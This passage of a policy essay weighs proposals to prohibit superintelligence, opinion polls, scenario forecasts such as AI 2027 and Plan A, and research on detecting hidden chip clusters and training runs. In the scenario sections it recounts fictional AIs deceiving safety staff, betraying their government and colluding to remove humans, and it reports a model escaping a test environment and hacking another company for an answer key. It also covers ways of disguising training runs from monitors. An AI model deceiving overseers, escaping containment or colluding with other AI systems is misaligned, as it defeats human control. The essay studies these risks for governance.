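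Licensing removes the need to recognise a superintelligence, but the regulator would still have to decide which systems need approval and how much evidence of control is enough. As with the MONITOR Act, approval at release might also come too late.

The institute has since become more specific. In September 2026, responding to a joint statement by heads of state, its policy director called for pressure on AI companies to limit recursive self-improvement immediately (Brakel's *We must pressure AI companies*). This limit is close to the trigger Hendrycks and colleagues defend, and a company could cross it well before it built a superintelligence. Other campaigners have stayed general. In *#TeamHuman*, a pledge promoted by popular video creators, Team Human asks for a global slowdown through international agreements but sets no threshold and no condition for speeding up again.

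### What the polls asked

The institute published a poll with the statement. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) surveyed 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025. Respondents first read a description of "superhuman AI", meaning systems that significantly exceed the best human performance at virtually all cognitive tasks. They also read that many researchers think such systems could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks, and that supporters expect enormous benefits while critics warn of extreme risks.

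The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 64% of respondents thought such AI should either never be developed or be developed only once it had been shown to be safe and controllable. About 30% said never, which leaves about 34% who would allow it under that condition. Only 5% wanted it as quickly as possible, which the report calls support for the status quo.

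The 5% figure makes the public look more united than it was. About 11% chose normal business processes over maximum speed, so 16% in total were content for development to continue. Another 16% gave answers that the pollsters classed as ambiguous. Tegmark's claim that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence includes the 11%, the ambiguous 16% and those who were unsure.

Later polls asked similar questions of likely voters:

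| Poll | Proposal | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, February 2026 | Prohibit superintelligence until there is scientific consensus on safety, with strong public support | 69% | 9% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | No AI smarter than humans until companies can demonstrate control | 82% | 8% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Temporary ban on AI more powerful than today's, or no regulation | 63% | 17% |
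| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | The same ban, or mandatory safety standards | 21% | 66% |

The February question, in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Principles* (2026), nearly repeats the statement. It was put to 1,004 people without a counterargument. Support was weaker than for the other principles about human control. On this question, 45% strongly agreed and 24% were not sure, whereas 69% strongly agreed that operators must be able to shut powerful AI down promptly.

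In the June poll of 1,007 people, support for the same temporary ban fell from 63% to 21% when respondents could choose mandatory standards instead. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) interprets the 63% as more a refusal to leave AI unregulated than a wish for prohibition.

That seems right, but the ban in the question is also stricter than the one in the statement. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) describes a ban on anything more powerful than existing systems, while the alternative included safeguards against AI evading human control. A voter could consistently prefer that alternative for the next few models and still want superintelligence banned.

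Two of these three polls come from an organisation campaigning for the ban, but Gallup also found low support for racing. In its nationally representative survey, 9% wanted the government to put the fastest possible development ahead of safety rules, and 80% would keep the rules even if AI developed more slowly. Gallup did not ask about prohibition.

### How each plan would end its restrictions

In reply to Alexander, Ball said he would have kept quiet if the statement had said superintelligence should never be built. He objected to the requirement to prove safety first, because he thought researchers would have to build at least large parts of a superintelligence to find out whether it was safe. This surprised Kokotajlo, who had assumed the conditions were a concession to people like Ball.

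Most of the other plans also say something about how their restrictions would end, though few go into much detail:

| Plan | When the restriction ends | What this depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | Scientific consensus and strong public buy-in | Evidence and consent |
| MIRI draft treaty | When AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous | Evidence, safeguards and agreement between the United States and China |
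| MAIM | When relations between states allow slow, jointly supervised development | Diplomacy |
| Global compute cap | No fixed end, but countries review the ceiling every year | Agreement |
| *A Narrow Path* | After 20 years | Time |
| *Keep the Future Human* | When countries agree to lift the caps | Agreement |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Never for superintelligence; for other advanced AI, when a new department has written safety rules | Regulation |
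| Data centre moratorium | When Congress passes a law to protect the public | Legislation |

Scher and colleagues give the fullest account of the evidence they would want. They suggest that alignment researchers should have a years-long record of solving problems in their field, and that experts should agree the methods would work on a superintelligence. They also call for strong controls on misuse and on the spread of the technology, and a globally monitored project to build it. World leaders might add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power. Scher and colleagues leave the exact terms open.

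Governments could meet the condition of a joint project by their own efforts, and the project would reduce the danger of a new race starting as soon as the ban ended. It would also be much like the global monopoly that Ball fears. Scher and colleagues respond that on the present course perhaps one to ten people would control the first superintelligence, with very little public oversight.

They also admit that the agreement might end for a much worse reason. Leaders who suspected that somebody was secretly building a superintelligence might abandon the restrictions and build one first, whether or not anyone had solved alignment.

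*Superintelligence Strategy* says less about evidence. In their conclusion, Hendrycks and colleagues imagine tensions easing as AI makes states richer and gives them more to gain from cooperation. States could then slowly automate AI research under multilateral supervision, with a low tolerance for risk and a negotiated division of the benefits. Such automation is otherwise the activity most likely to provoke sabotage, but it would become acceptable because rivals were supervising it together. The authors don't say how low the risk should be, and they give the public no formal part in the decision.

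A fixed period, such as ControlAI's 20 years, is the easiest condition to verify, but it could end before anyone knew how to develop superintelligence safely. Conditions based on evidence avoid this problem but require someone to judge the evidence. Under the Future of Life Institute's statement, the ban would stay in force if experts disagreed about safety. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty also relies on expert judgment, but it puts the burden of proof on those who want to halt development, so developers could continue if the experts disagreed.

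### Who could certify a scientific consensus

The statement requires a consensus that superintelligence *will* be developed safely, while the February 2026 poll referred to a consensus that it *can* be. The first is much harder to establish, because scientists might agree that a safe method exists and still doubt that a company in a hurry would use it. They would have to judge the company as well as the method, which is a good reason to ask them about a particular project.

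Governments could start by surveying researchers. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents from top AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at every task. Governments could repeat the question and decide in advance what result would count as consensus, for example fewer than 5% of researchers giving a chance of 10% or more.

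They would also have to decide who counts as a scientist. Staff at the leading companies know the most about unreleased systems, but they stand to gain from a favourable answer. Tegmark would exclude anyone with money at stake, which would make the panel more independent but less well informed. Letting company staff give evidence without voting might be a reasonable compromise.

A survey measures opinion, which could be wrong. Tegmark would like companies to calculate the risk, and gives the example of nuclear reactors, whose builders must show that they expect less than one meltdown in 10,000 years. Engineers can make such estimates partly because they can test the components. Ball similarly says that aircraft regulators check things like turbine chemistry and do not ask for proof that a plane will never crash. Nobody has a comparable list of components to test for a superintelligence.

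MIRI's idea of a track record seems more promising, but a run of successes would be weak evidence on its own. Suppose researchers align *n* new models in a row without a failure, and each had the same independent chance of failing. The highest failure rate consistent with this, at 95% confidence, is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*. Thirty successes would therefore be consistent with a failure rate of almost 10%, the level of extinction risk that Scher and colleagues call unacceptable. To get below 1%, researchers would need about 300 successes. Even then, the result would apply to a superintelligence only if it resembled the weaker models they had practised on, and under a ban they could not practise on anything close to it.

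The record would be more convincing if it showed that researchers understood their models. Researchers could predict in writing how each new model would behave in unfamiliar situations, including ones where it could gain by deceiving people, and outside testers could score the predictions. A panel that included scientists nominated by rival governments could then estimate the risk of a specific project. Governments would need to set the pass mark before any company had a system waiting for approval, because the pressure to approve it would then be enormous.

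### What would count as public consent

The statement does not specify whose buy-in is needed or how strong it must be. The polls above covered only Americans, although a superintelligence built in the United States could affect everyone. One of Mowshowitz's readers doubted that any technology, from fire to television, had ever met the two conditions, and suspected they were an excuse to hold AI back more or less forever.

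The 2025 poll suggests that consent is possible but would be limited and depend on the science. If the 34% who wanted to wait for proof of safety were all satisfied, they would join the 16% already content with development, bringing support to about half. Adding everyone who gave ambiguous answers would bring it to about two thirds. The 30% who said never would have to change their minds for support to go much higher.

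Many people might prefer to leave the decision to experts. When Bryson Gillette asked who should determine whether and how to develop advanced AI, respondents most often chose international scientific organisations and national regulators; AI companies came fourth. But one in five trusted nobody for guidance on AI safety. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) points out that researchers have paid little attention to whom the public would trust to oversee AI.

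An opinion poll would be a poor final test, because whoever chose the alternatives could move the result by 40 points. A vote on a published treaty amendment would be better, since voters or their representatives would be judging a particular project and its safeguards. Each member country could hold the vote in its legislature or by referendum. This would work less well in countries without free elections, where a vote mainly reflects what the government wants.

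Rival governments might also disagree about whether the conditions had been met. If American scientists and voters approved a project that Chinese scientists considered unsafe, the United States would think it was entitled to proceed, while China would see a bid for dominance. Under MAIM, China might respond with sabotage. Under MIRI's draft, it could use its veto, though either country could also use its veto after the danger had passed.

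## Scenario forecasts: which events make governments act

Strategy papers and treaty drafts describe how governments should respond to a trigger, while scenario forecasts estimate how they would respond and how long they would have. In *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a fictional American company, OpenBrain, builds superintelligence by December 2027 while a Chinese rival, DeepCent, trails by a few months. OpenBrain uses each of its models, Agent-1, Agent-2 and so on, to help build the next. The story splits into two endings in October 2027, when a committee votes on whether to slow down.

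### The events in AI 2027

Each government in the story reacts to events as it learns of them, and none announces a trigger in advance. The last column shows the number of months until superintelligence in the ending where OpenBrain keeps racing.

| Date | Event | Who knows, and could the rival tell? | What governments do | Months left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | China pools its AI research and starts concentrating chips at one nuclear power plant | China; satellites could probably see a site this big | The US does nothing in particular | 18 |
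| February 2027 | OpenBrain shows officials Agent-2, which is almost as good as the best human hackers | About 200 staff, 50 officials and China's spies | The President decides against nationalising OpenBrain for now, and asks for better security | 10 |
| February 2027 | China steals Agent-2 | Both governments | The US guards OpenBrain and launches cyberattacks on DeepCent; both sides move forces around Taiwan | 10 |
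| March 2027 | Agent-3 outperforms the best human programmers | OpenBrain and, by May, the President; one spy still reports to China | The US requires security clearances for staff | 9 |
| July 2027 | OpenBrain announces AGI and releases a smaller Agent-3 | Everyone | The President refuses to slow OpenBrain down | 5 |
| August 2027 | AI makes OpenBrain's research 25 times as fast | The White House, and China through its last spy | The US tightens chip exports and plans for strikes on Chinese data centres; China seeks a treaty | 4 |
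| September 2027 | Safety staff find signs that Agent-4 is working against them | OpenBrain only | Nothing | 3 |
| October 2027 | A whistleblower leaks the finding to the *New York Times* | Everyone | Congress issues subpoenas, other countries demand a pause, and officials join a committee overseeing OpenBrain | 2 |

Until the leak, the American government responds to almost everything by protecting or extending its lead. The theft of Agent-2 and the sudden acceleration in August both make it more determined to win. China, which is behind, asks for an arms control treaty but does not get one. In the racing ending, China offers large concessions in November, partly because its safety researchers have frightened the General Secretary, but OpenBrain's leaders see no reason to stop while they are winning. If real governments behaved like this, they would probably find it easier to agree on a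 trigger while each still thought it might lose the race.

The cyberattacks after the theft do little damage, because China has already disconnected its main site from the internet. By then the site holds 40% of China's AI computing power. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to treat this kind of hardening as a provocation, and in the story it happens before anyone tries sabotage.

Agent-3 overtakes human programmers, but this draws little reaction. The President's advisers agree that AGI is close but not on what to do about it. Britain does not hear of it, because OpenBrain had promised to share models with British testers before "deployment", which it defined as external release. The MONITOR Act could leave the same gap for models used only internally.

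In the scenario, China learns about American progress mostly from spies. It loses the last of them in August, so it has no inside source when OpenBrain's staff find the most alarming evidence a month later. Every improvement in American security makes it harder for China to tell whether a trigger has been met. This supports Delaney's argument that a country relying on MAIM should want its rival's security to be imperfect.

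The leak is the only event that gives the public a chance to stop OpenBrain, but it doesn't determine the outcome. The committee votes 6–4 to continue in one ending and 6–4 to slow down in the other.

### How the authors measure research speed

The "25 times" in the table is what Kokotajlo and colleagues call the AI R&D progress multiplier. If a company's researchers make as much progress in one week with AI as they would in 1.5 weeks without it, the multiplier is 1.5. The measure includes time spent waiting for experiments to run, so it rises much more slowly than AI's coding speed. In March 2027 OpenBrain has the equivalent of 50,000 copies of its best programmer, each working at 30 times human speed, but its multiplier is only 4.

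In the story, the multiplier is 1.5 in early 2026, 3 in January 2027, 4 in March, 10 in June, 25 in August and 50 in September. It applies only to progress from better algorithms, which the authors take to be about half of AI progress. The other half comes from more computation, which grows at its usual pace. A multiplier of *m* therefore makes overall progress about (*m* + 1)/2 times as fast as normal, or 5.5 times when *m* is 10.

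The multiplier also compares speeds at a given moment, so it does not imply endless progress. If people would have reached physical limits after ten more years of work, AI with a multiplier of 100 would reach them in about five weeks.

The authors use these figures to date the later part of the story. For each step, such as going from an AI that outperforms human programmers to one that outperforms human researchers, they estimate how long people alone would take and how much AI would speed up the work. If people alone needed four years and AI made the work 10 times faster on average, the step would take about five months, roughly as long as it takes in the story, from March to August. Both estimates are largely judgement, and the authors describe them as highly uncertain.

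A multiplier would be hard to use as a trigger because it compares what a company achieved with what it would have achieved without AI, which nobody can observe. In the story, officials can easily dismiss a doubling or tripling of research speed as the equivalent of good personal assistants. They take the acceleration seriously when the multiplier reaches 25, with four months left.

### Warning time and response time

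OpenBrain does far more research in those four months than in the months before them. If the multiplier changed only on the dates given, OpenBrain would make 32 months' worth of algorithmic progress between March and July, and more than ten years' worth between August and October. While a government waited a month for better evidence, OpenBrain would make four months of progress at the ordinary rate if the month was April, and four years if it was September.

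Some responses take much longer than others. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander, a co-author of AI 2027, writes that equipment for monitoring what a rival's data centres are doing would take one or two years to prepare. The table compares this response and several from other plans with the dates in the racing ending.

| Response | Time needed | Last event that leaves enough time |
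|---|---|---|
| A challenge inspection under MIRI's draft, if the treaty is already in force | At least 6 days | The leak, October 2027 |
| The register of chips under MIRI's draft | 120 days | The acceleration, August 2027, with almost no time to spare |
| Most measures in the SAFE AI Act | 18 months | The concentration of chips, mid-2026, with almost no time to spare |
| Monitoring equipment for data centres | 1 to 2 years | The concentration of chips, if the work takes no more than 18 months |

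The slower responses would have to begin before anything dramatic happened. A large concentration of chips is visible early, but it is weak evidence of danger, since a country might build one to run ordinary services. The leak is the strongest evidence, but by then only governments with inspectors already in place could do much. Abecassis has the same worry about using automated research as a trigger.

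Sabotage could begin quickly, but in the ending where OpenBrain slows down, it causes only a short delay. American cyberattacks, and the precautions China takes against them, slow DeepCent by about 25% at first and 40% later. A project with four months of work left would finish 1.3 months late at the first rate and 2.7 months late at the second. That might give diplomats enough time to finish a deal that was nearly ready, but not to negotiate one from the start.

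All these intervals could be wrong by a lot. Kokotajlo and colleagues think the progress they describe for 2027 could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower. At a fifth of the speed, governments would have more than four years after the theft and ten months after the leak, enough time for several of the responses in the table. At five times the speed, they would have 12 days after the leak.

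### The agreement in the slower ending

In the slower ending, OpenBrain's safety researchers establish that Agent-4 has been lying, shut it down and build a model whose reasoning people can read. This delays superintelligence by only four months, to April 2028. The President also has OpenBrain take over most of its American rivals' computing power, which raises its share of the world total from 20% to 50%.

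By December 2027, China fears that it will never catch up and considers going to war if it cannot get a mutual slowdown. The scenario cites the original MAIM paper at this point. The two governments already have technical means of checking an agreement, but they do nothing because neither wants to look weak and neither is convinced that the other could not cheat.

The two countries do not agree on a treaty until July 2028, three months after OpenBrain has built superintelligence. That is too late to stop superintelligence from being built, but it prevents a war. Their AI systems negotiate most of the treaty and together design a new AI, Consensus-1, whose first priority is to enforce it, as well as chips that can run only Consensus-1. Each country then replaces its old chips in stages, while international monitors check that both keep pace.

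The agreement gets harder to break as governments replace more of their chips. A government that reneged after replacing 30% of its chips would have to fight that 30% of its own computing power as well as all of its rival's. Each country's new AI would search for hidden chips, so the monitors do not need to find every one.

All this depends on Consensus-1 actually having the goals the treaty specifies. In the slower ending, China's negotiating AI secretly cares nothing for China and betrays it, and a coup eventually topples the Chinese government. In the racing ending, a similar deal in 2029 is a bargain between two AI systems that both want to remove humans as an obstacle. Governments could therefore use this method only after solving alignment, but most of the plans propose a prohibition to allow time to solve it.

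The appendix on verification includes a cruder option that works without trustworthy AI: both countries switch off their AI chips, and inspectors check that the chips stay off. A country that hid 5% of its computing power could still do research at about 5% of the earlier speed. That leak might be tolerable for a few years, but it would eventually favour whichever country was better at smuggling. The shutdown would also be extremely expensive for both countries.

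The authors do not recommend either ending. In July 2026 they published a scenario about what they think governments should do instead.

### Plan A

*AI 2040*, also called Plan A, is a scenario from the AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo leads. In it, the United States and China make a deal that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. It describes in detail the kind of slowdown that some critics of MIRI's draft preferred to a halt.

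Alexander describes a deal set off by several "Mythos moments" rather than a single threshold. The name is presumably a reference to Anthropic's Claude Mythos models. These moments convince the American government that it is losing control of events, and it also realises that it cannot slow down alone without helping China. A president then proposes joint regulation, and China accepts because it shares some of the same fears and is losing the race anyway. In 80,000 Hours' podcast interview with Kokotajlo, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the interviewer places the president's decision in 2028 or 2029. That would be one or two years before superintelligence would otherwise arrive, which is about as long as the monitoring equipment would take to prepare. If the president waited for the last warning, work on the equipment would probably need to have started already.

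The deal bans rapid, AI-driven acceleration of AI research. The two countries take joint control of the supply of new chips, trace existing ones through sales records, and move them to data centres that both countries can audit. They expect to find 98.5% of the chips. AI companies keep training better models under a ceiling that the governments raise together, then pause in the mid-2030s at about the level of the best human experts. If alignment is still unsolved, the pause can continue indefinitely.

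If the deal breaks down, each side can destroy the data centres the other has built since the deal began. One method is to give each government kill switches for its rival's chips. Another is to build new data centres in third countries. The United States might put some in Mongolia and China might put some in Canada, where the rival could destroy them without starting a world war. Kokotajlo wants each side to have this ability because the world might by then have 10 or 100 times as much computing power as when the deal began, and a renewed race would go much faster.

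This is a clearer threat than MAIM's, since both sides agree beforehand on what the other may destroy. But carrying it out would only return both countries to roughly the computing power they had when they signed, which was already enough to frighten them into a deal. Whichever side had learned more since then might also restart in a stronger position, although Plan A reduces this risk by making frontier research public.

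The authors worry less about the hidden 1.5% of chips because they calculate that a secret project using them would need more than a decade to reach runaway progress. But *additional research for plan a* reports that team members had different intuitions about secret projects and remain quite uncertain. If a secret project needed much less time, it could win during the pause.

Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the two governments would still have to trust inspectors, monitoring hardware and whoever settles disputes. He adds that, by the project's own assessment, core work on inspection and large-scale monitoring either has not started or is not on track. A reader of the group's announcement doubted that politicians would connect AI with China in the way the story requires, and thought a frightened government would be more likely to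 take over its own AI companies.

The authors give something like Plan A a 5–20% chance of happening, and Kokotajlo thinks it would still carry about a 15% risk of total catastrophe. He now believes the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He argues that Chinese developers depend heavily on American advances, so slowing the American ones would slow both. The United States could then act on a trigger before China agreed to it, but would have to accept some risk of losing its lead.

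Other groups have written scenarios in which AI advances much more slowly. The think tank CFG published five, arranged by the speed of progress and by how few organisations control it. In one, a shortage of data limits progress and models still fail at basic reasoning in 2026. In that scenario, MIRI's compute cap would ban a lot of harmless training, while nobody would come close to meeting a trigger based on automated research. The British Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) is also meant to help policymakers prepare for different futures, but it carries a notice that it is not a statement of policy.

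### Later dates and early scores

The forecasts behind AI 2027 have since moved later. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote it, said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the story's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median forecast when they began writing. He and his co-authors updated their forecasting model in December 2025, and the encyclopaedia article *AI Futures Project* lists press reports from January 2026 that Kokotajlo had delayed his timeline. By July 2026 his median date for the full automation of AI research was the end of 2028, more than a year later than in the story.

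A later date may also mean a longer warning. Kokotajlo and colleagues reason that if AI takes longer than expected to outperform human programmers, the later steps are probably harder too. In AI 2027, superintelligence follows about four months after AI overtakes human researchers. Kokotajlo's new median and the 2030 date in Plan A are one to two years apart, although they come from different exercises and may not be comparable. A gap that long would make a trigger based on automated research much more useful.

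The authors and their associates think the scenario's predictions have held up well so far. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the length of programming tasks AI can complete seems to be growing faster than exponentially, which was one of the scenario's more controversial predictions. He conceded that this is hard to confirm because models have become too capable for the test to measure. Astral Codex Ten credits the scenario with predicting that coding agents would take off in early 2026.

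These successes mostly concern trends that the authors could extrapolate in 2025. They warn that their forecast is much less reliable after 2026, when AI starts to speed up its own development. Most of the events that governments respond to come after that, so nobody can yet check the parts of the scenario that matter most for triggers.

One real event resembles those in the scenarios. In AI 2027, safety staff discover in January 2027 that Agent-2 might be able to escape and copy itself. By July 2026, an OpenAI model had used unknown software flaws to break out of a test environment and hack another company, Hugging Face, in search of an answer key. American legislators have cited escapes of this kind in support of new bills, but no government has publicly responded by threatening a rival's AI projects.

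### How much weight a scenario can bear

Lifland accepts that any story this detailed is unlikely to come true as written. If each of the eight events in the first table had an 80% chance of following the one before, the whole sequence would have about a 17% chance. The story and its supporting forecasts were written in parallel, so the forecasts are partly a check on a plot the writers already had in mind.

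Even an improbable scenario can reveal a gap in a plan if its timing is plausible. For example, if an inspection system takes 18 months to set up, its supporters need a trigger that comes earlier than the leak or a reason to expect slower progress. A scenario can also show that the people who first learn of a danger may have no power to act on it, as with OpenBrain's safety staff.

Tabletop exercises, in which people play governments and companies through an imagined crisis, can test whether other people would make the choices that a scenario's author wrote for those roles. Kokotajlo and colleagues ran some while writing their scenario and found that playing the crisis forced them to be much more concrete about the strategic situation. Their appendix does not record who played or which events made players act, so it offers little evidence about triggers. Organisers could learn more by running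 the same crisis several times with different players, changing nothing in the crisis except when the warning arrives, and recording what first makes each government act.

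## Detection studies: which chip and compute triggers could be monitored

The earliest warning in AI 2027 is a concentration of chips at a Chinese power plant, which satellites could probably photograph 18 months before superintelligence. A treaty based on hardware would require governments to find much smaller sites and determine what the chips inside were doing. Researchers have studied both problems using public records, single chips and simulations. Intelligence agencies can probably do better, but they don't publish their results.

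### Finding a cluster and catching a run

Scher and colleagues think a cluster of 100,000 H100s is easy to find and that one of 10,000 probably is too. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect the search to become difficult below 100. Larger clusters are easier to find mainly because they use more electricity. An H100 draws about 700 watts, nearly all of which turns into heat that the building must remove. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) worked out what cooling equipment an observer would see outside sites of different sizes.

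| H100s | Can others find it? | Power for the chips alone | Cooling equipment outside | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Easily | 70 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 3 hours |
| 10,000 | Probably | 7 MW | The same, on a smaller scale | 28 hours |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 0.7 MW | Air-cooled chillers, like those on hospitals and supermarkets | 12 days |
| 100 | Difficult below this size | 70 kW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 117 days |

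The times assume 8-bit precision and chips running at half their top speed. The power figures leave out cooling and the rest of each server, so Koopmanschap and Barten allow about 10 MW for a site with 10,000 chips.

A cluster of 100,000 chips could finish a banned run in an afternoon, while the MIRI draft's inspection procedure takes about six days. Nobody would catch that run in progress unless inspectors or instruments were already at the site. A cluster of 100 chips would need almost four months, which is long enough for an inspection if inspectors know where the cluster is. Finding clusters in advance therefore matters more than catching runs in progress.

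The table makes small clusters look more dangerous than they are at present, because 10²⁴ FLOP is a cautious limit. The largest training runs of 2025 used about 500 times as much. A hidden cluster of 100,000 H100s would need about two months to match one of those runs, a cluster of 10,000 would need 19 months, and a cluster of 1,000 would need 16 years. A site small enough to escape notice could repeatedly exceed MIRI's limit without training a model near the frontier, at least until algorithms improved.

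### What satellite surveys have found

The best-known public survey is by Epoch AI. Its *Methodology* explains that staff look for candidate sites in news reports, satellite images and their own earlier research, then use images, permits and company disclosures to estimate each site's power and computing capacity. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the sites identified so far hold 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips.

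That is a low share, but Epoch AI was looking only for the largest sites. 404 Media's *Researchers are hunting America for hidden datacenters* quotes Epoch AI as saying that many data centres below 100 MW could add up to a significant amount of computing power. Epoch AI also cannot always tell which company is using a site, or how much.

The survey probably works best in the United States, where permits are often public. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* says it tracks American construction, although Epoch AI's *AI data centers* now includes a report on a Huawei site in China. A success rate measured in the United States may therefore overstate how well the survey would work in the countries that the United States would most want to check.

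The 10 MW lower limit for satellite detection comes from a classifier Joshua Clymer built in 2025. It recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW). Four sites are very few, and Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge relying on this one analysis.

The study of buildings gives an independent reason to expect a detection limit in about the same place. The cooling towers used by large data centres make economic sense only above 5 to 10 MW, so a 1 MW site has none. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. A site with 10,000 H100s fits into about 2,000 square metres, so a row of cooling towers stands out beside a building that small.

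Electricity records have a similar limit. Data centres use power steadily day and night, unlike offices, but so do cryptocurrency mines and refrigerated warehouses. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, few enough for inspectors to visit every one. There are 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above 100 kW, and millions of other commercial customers use about that much power.

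Combining methods should help, provided they fail for different reasons. If three independent methods each had a 50% chance of finding a site, there would be an 88% chance that at least one would find it. But satellites and drones both photograph the outside of a building, so a site that looks ordinary from a satellite will probably look ordinary from a drone. The same problem arose in seismology, where more readings could not remove an error they all shared. Adding sales records and informants would therefore improve detection more than adding another source of images.

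All these figures are for sites that nobody is trying to conceal. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that others could not completely rule out a site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if a government tried to hide it. Both think the top of that range would be difficult to conceal. A search that finds nothing is therefore fairly good evidence against a very large secret project but weak evidence against a medium-sized one.

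### Following the chips

Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that inspectors should track chips instead of data centres. They expect fairly small clusters, of perhaps 5,000 chips, to become a concern if developers can link many of them together. Satellites already can't reliably find clusters of that size.

Chips are easiest to track at the factory, because few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all the most advanced processors, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch firm ASML makes the lithography machines. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could build a secret factory for frontier AI chips today, and that this will probably remain true for some years. If inspectors could not track a factory's output, governments could close it.

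The chips already in circulation are a bigger problem. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.1 million to China, and the remaining 3.4 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that more work would leave around a million chips unaccounted for, and treat that number as a rough upper bound on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

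A million H100s in one place could match the largest training run of 2025 in about six days. They would also draw 700 MW, which would be hard to miss, so this upper bound is much larger than any cluster likely to exist. Still, it shows that sales records alone are not enough.

Smuggling accounts for some of the gap. Epoch AI's *Chip smuggling* adds up public allegations of diverted or missing chips and gets almost 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, a quarter of what China is estimated to have imported legally or made itself. Most of the allegations are unproven, and some of the chips may never have reached China. Epoch AI is still almost certain that the true total is higher, since journalists and officials probably miss most smuggling.

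Even if two governments working together could find 98.5% of chips, as the Plan A team estimates, they would miss about 300,000 of today's stock, which is coincidentally close to Epoch AI's smuggling total. A comment in the discussion of *additional research for plan a* gives the team's median estimate of a secret project's computing power as 1.5 million H100-equivalents. That estimate assumes a future with far more chips and does not yet account for the chance that the project is discovered.

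*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) suggests checking random samples of chips from manufacture to destruction. Sampling can detect large diversions with little work. If 1% of the world's chips, or 200,000, had left their declared sites, inspectors who looked for 300 chips chosen at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. To detect the loss of 1,000 chips, they would have to check about 60,000. Sampling also requires a complete list of chips, so it suits new chips better than the million or so with no known owner.

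### Telling training from inference

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to distinguish banned training from permitted inference. When a large model is being trained, all the chips work on a batch of data, which takes a lot of power, and then exchange their results, which takes less. They repeat this cycle about once a second. Requests to a chatbot arrive at random and finish at different times, so the chips that serve it have no regular cycle.

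Chips also need very fast connections to exchange results during training. Scher and colleagues point out that, with 2025 algorithms, chips joined only by slow cables can run models but cannot train large ones. Inspectors could check the cables once and seal them, which would be simpler than interpreting measurements every day.

For sites with fast connections, *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tests whether a meter on the incoming power supply could detect the rhythm of training. The meter needs to take only two readings a second, and inspectors could fit it to an existing building without trusting the owner's equipment. The rhythm of a real run drifts as chips overheat or network links get congested, so the paper uses a method from sonar and gravitational-wave searches for tracking a drifting signal. On simulated data, the method detected at least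 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings and mistook inference for training 1% of the time.

They also tested eight ways an operator might disguise a run. The most effective hid up to 73% of the five-minute recordings, but over a whole day the detection method still caught at least 87% of the runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. In small experiments, the disguise also meant that training took roughly two to four times as much computation to reach the same result. An operator using it would therefore need many more chips or much more time, and either would make discovery more likely.

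Even with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, inspectors who monitored 500 large data centres and analysed each day separately would get about 180 false alarms a year. Inspectors already inside the buildings could clear most of these up quickly. A government that relied on leaked meter readings, as it might under MAIM, would have to guess which alarms were real.

The results depend on a simulated data centre, and nobody has yet tried the method on a real one. In the simulation, the main job accounted for 90% of the AI work's peak power, so the test provides little evidence about sites that train only occasionally. Other machinery with a regular cycle can also set off the alarm. A banned run on 100,000 chips could finish in three hours, so the meter would collect much less than a day of data.

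Sensors closer to the chips pick up more detail. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single H200, a successor to the H100. They recorded 17 models during inference and three kinds of training, and also recorded 25 non-AI workloads. Kimpson and colleagues report that this method identified training with 97% accuracy.

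*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) repeated the analysis on the same recordings at about a fiftieth of the sampling rate and reached 91%. It then tested classifiers built in the same way on its own recordings. One that Gargiulo and Kulp had designed to resist disguises also flagged every period in which a chip was processing a user's prompt, a normal part of running a chatbot. Inspectors could not use that version because it would flag every honest company that runs a chatbot.

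An option with less overhead is to use readings that the chips already produce. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used these to identify training with 98.2% accuracy, but accuracy was only 43–87% on the hardest disguised cases. The readings also come from hardware under the owner's control. To try to avoid this weakness, *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) measures timing and memory behaviour without relying on the chip's own software. These measurements indicate how busy a chip is, which is less information than a treaty would require.

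### Distributed training and reinforcement learning

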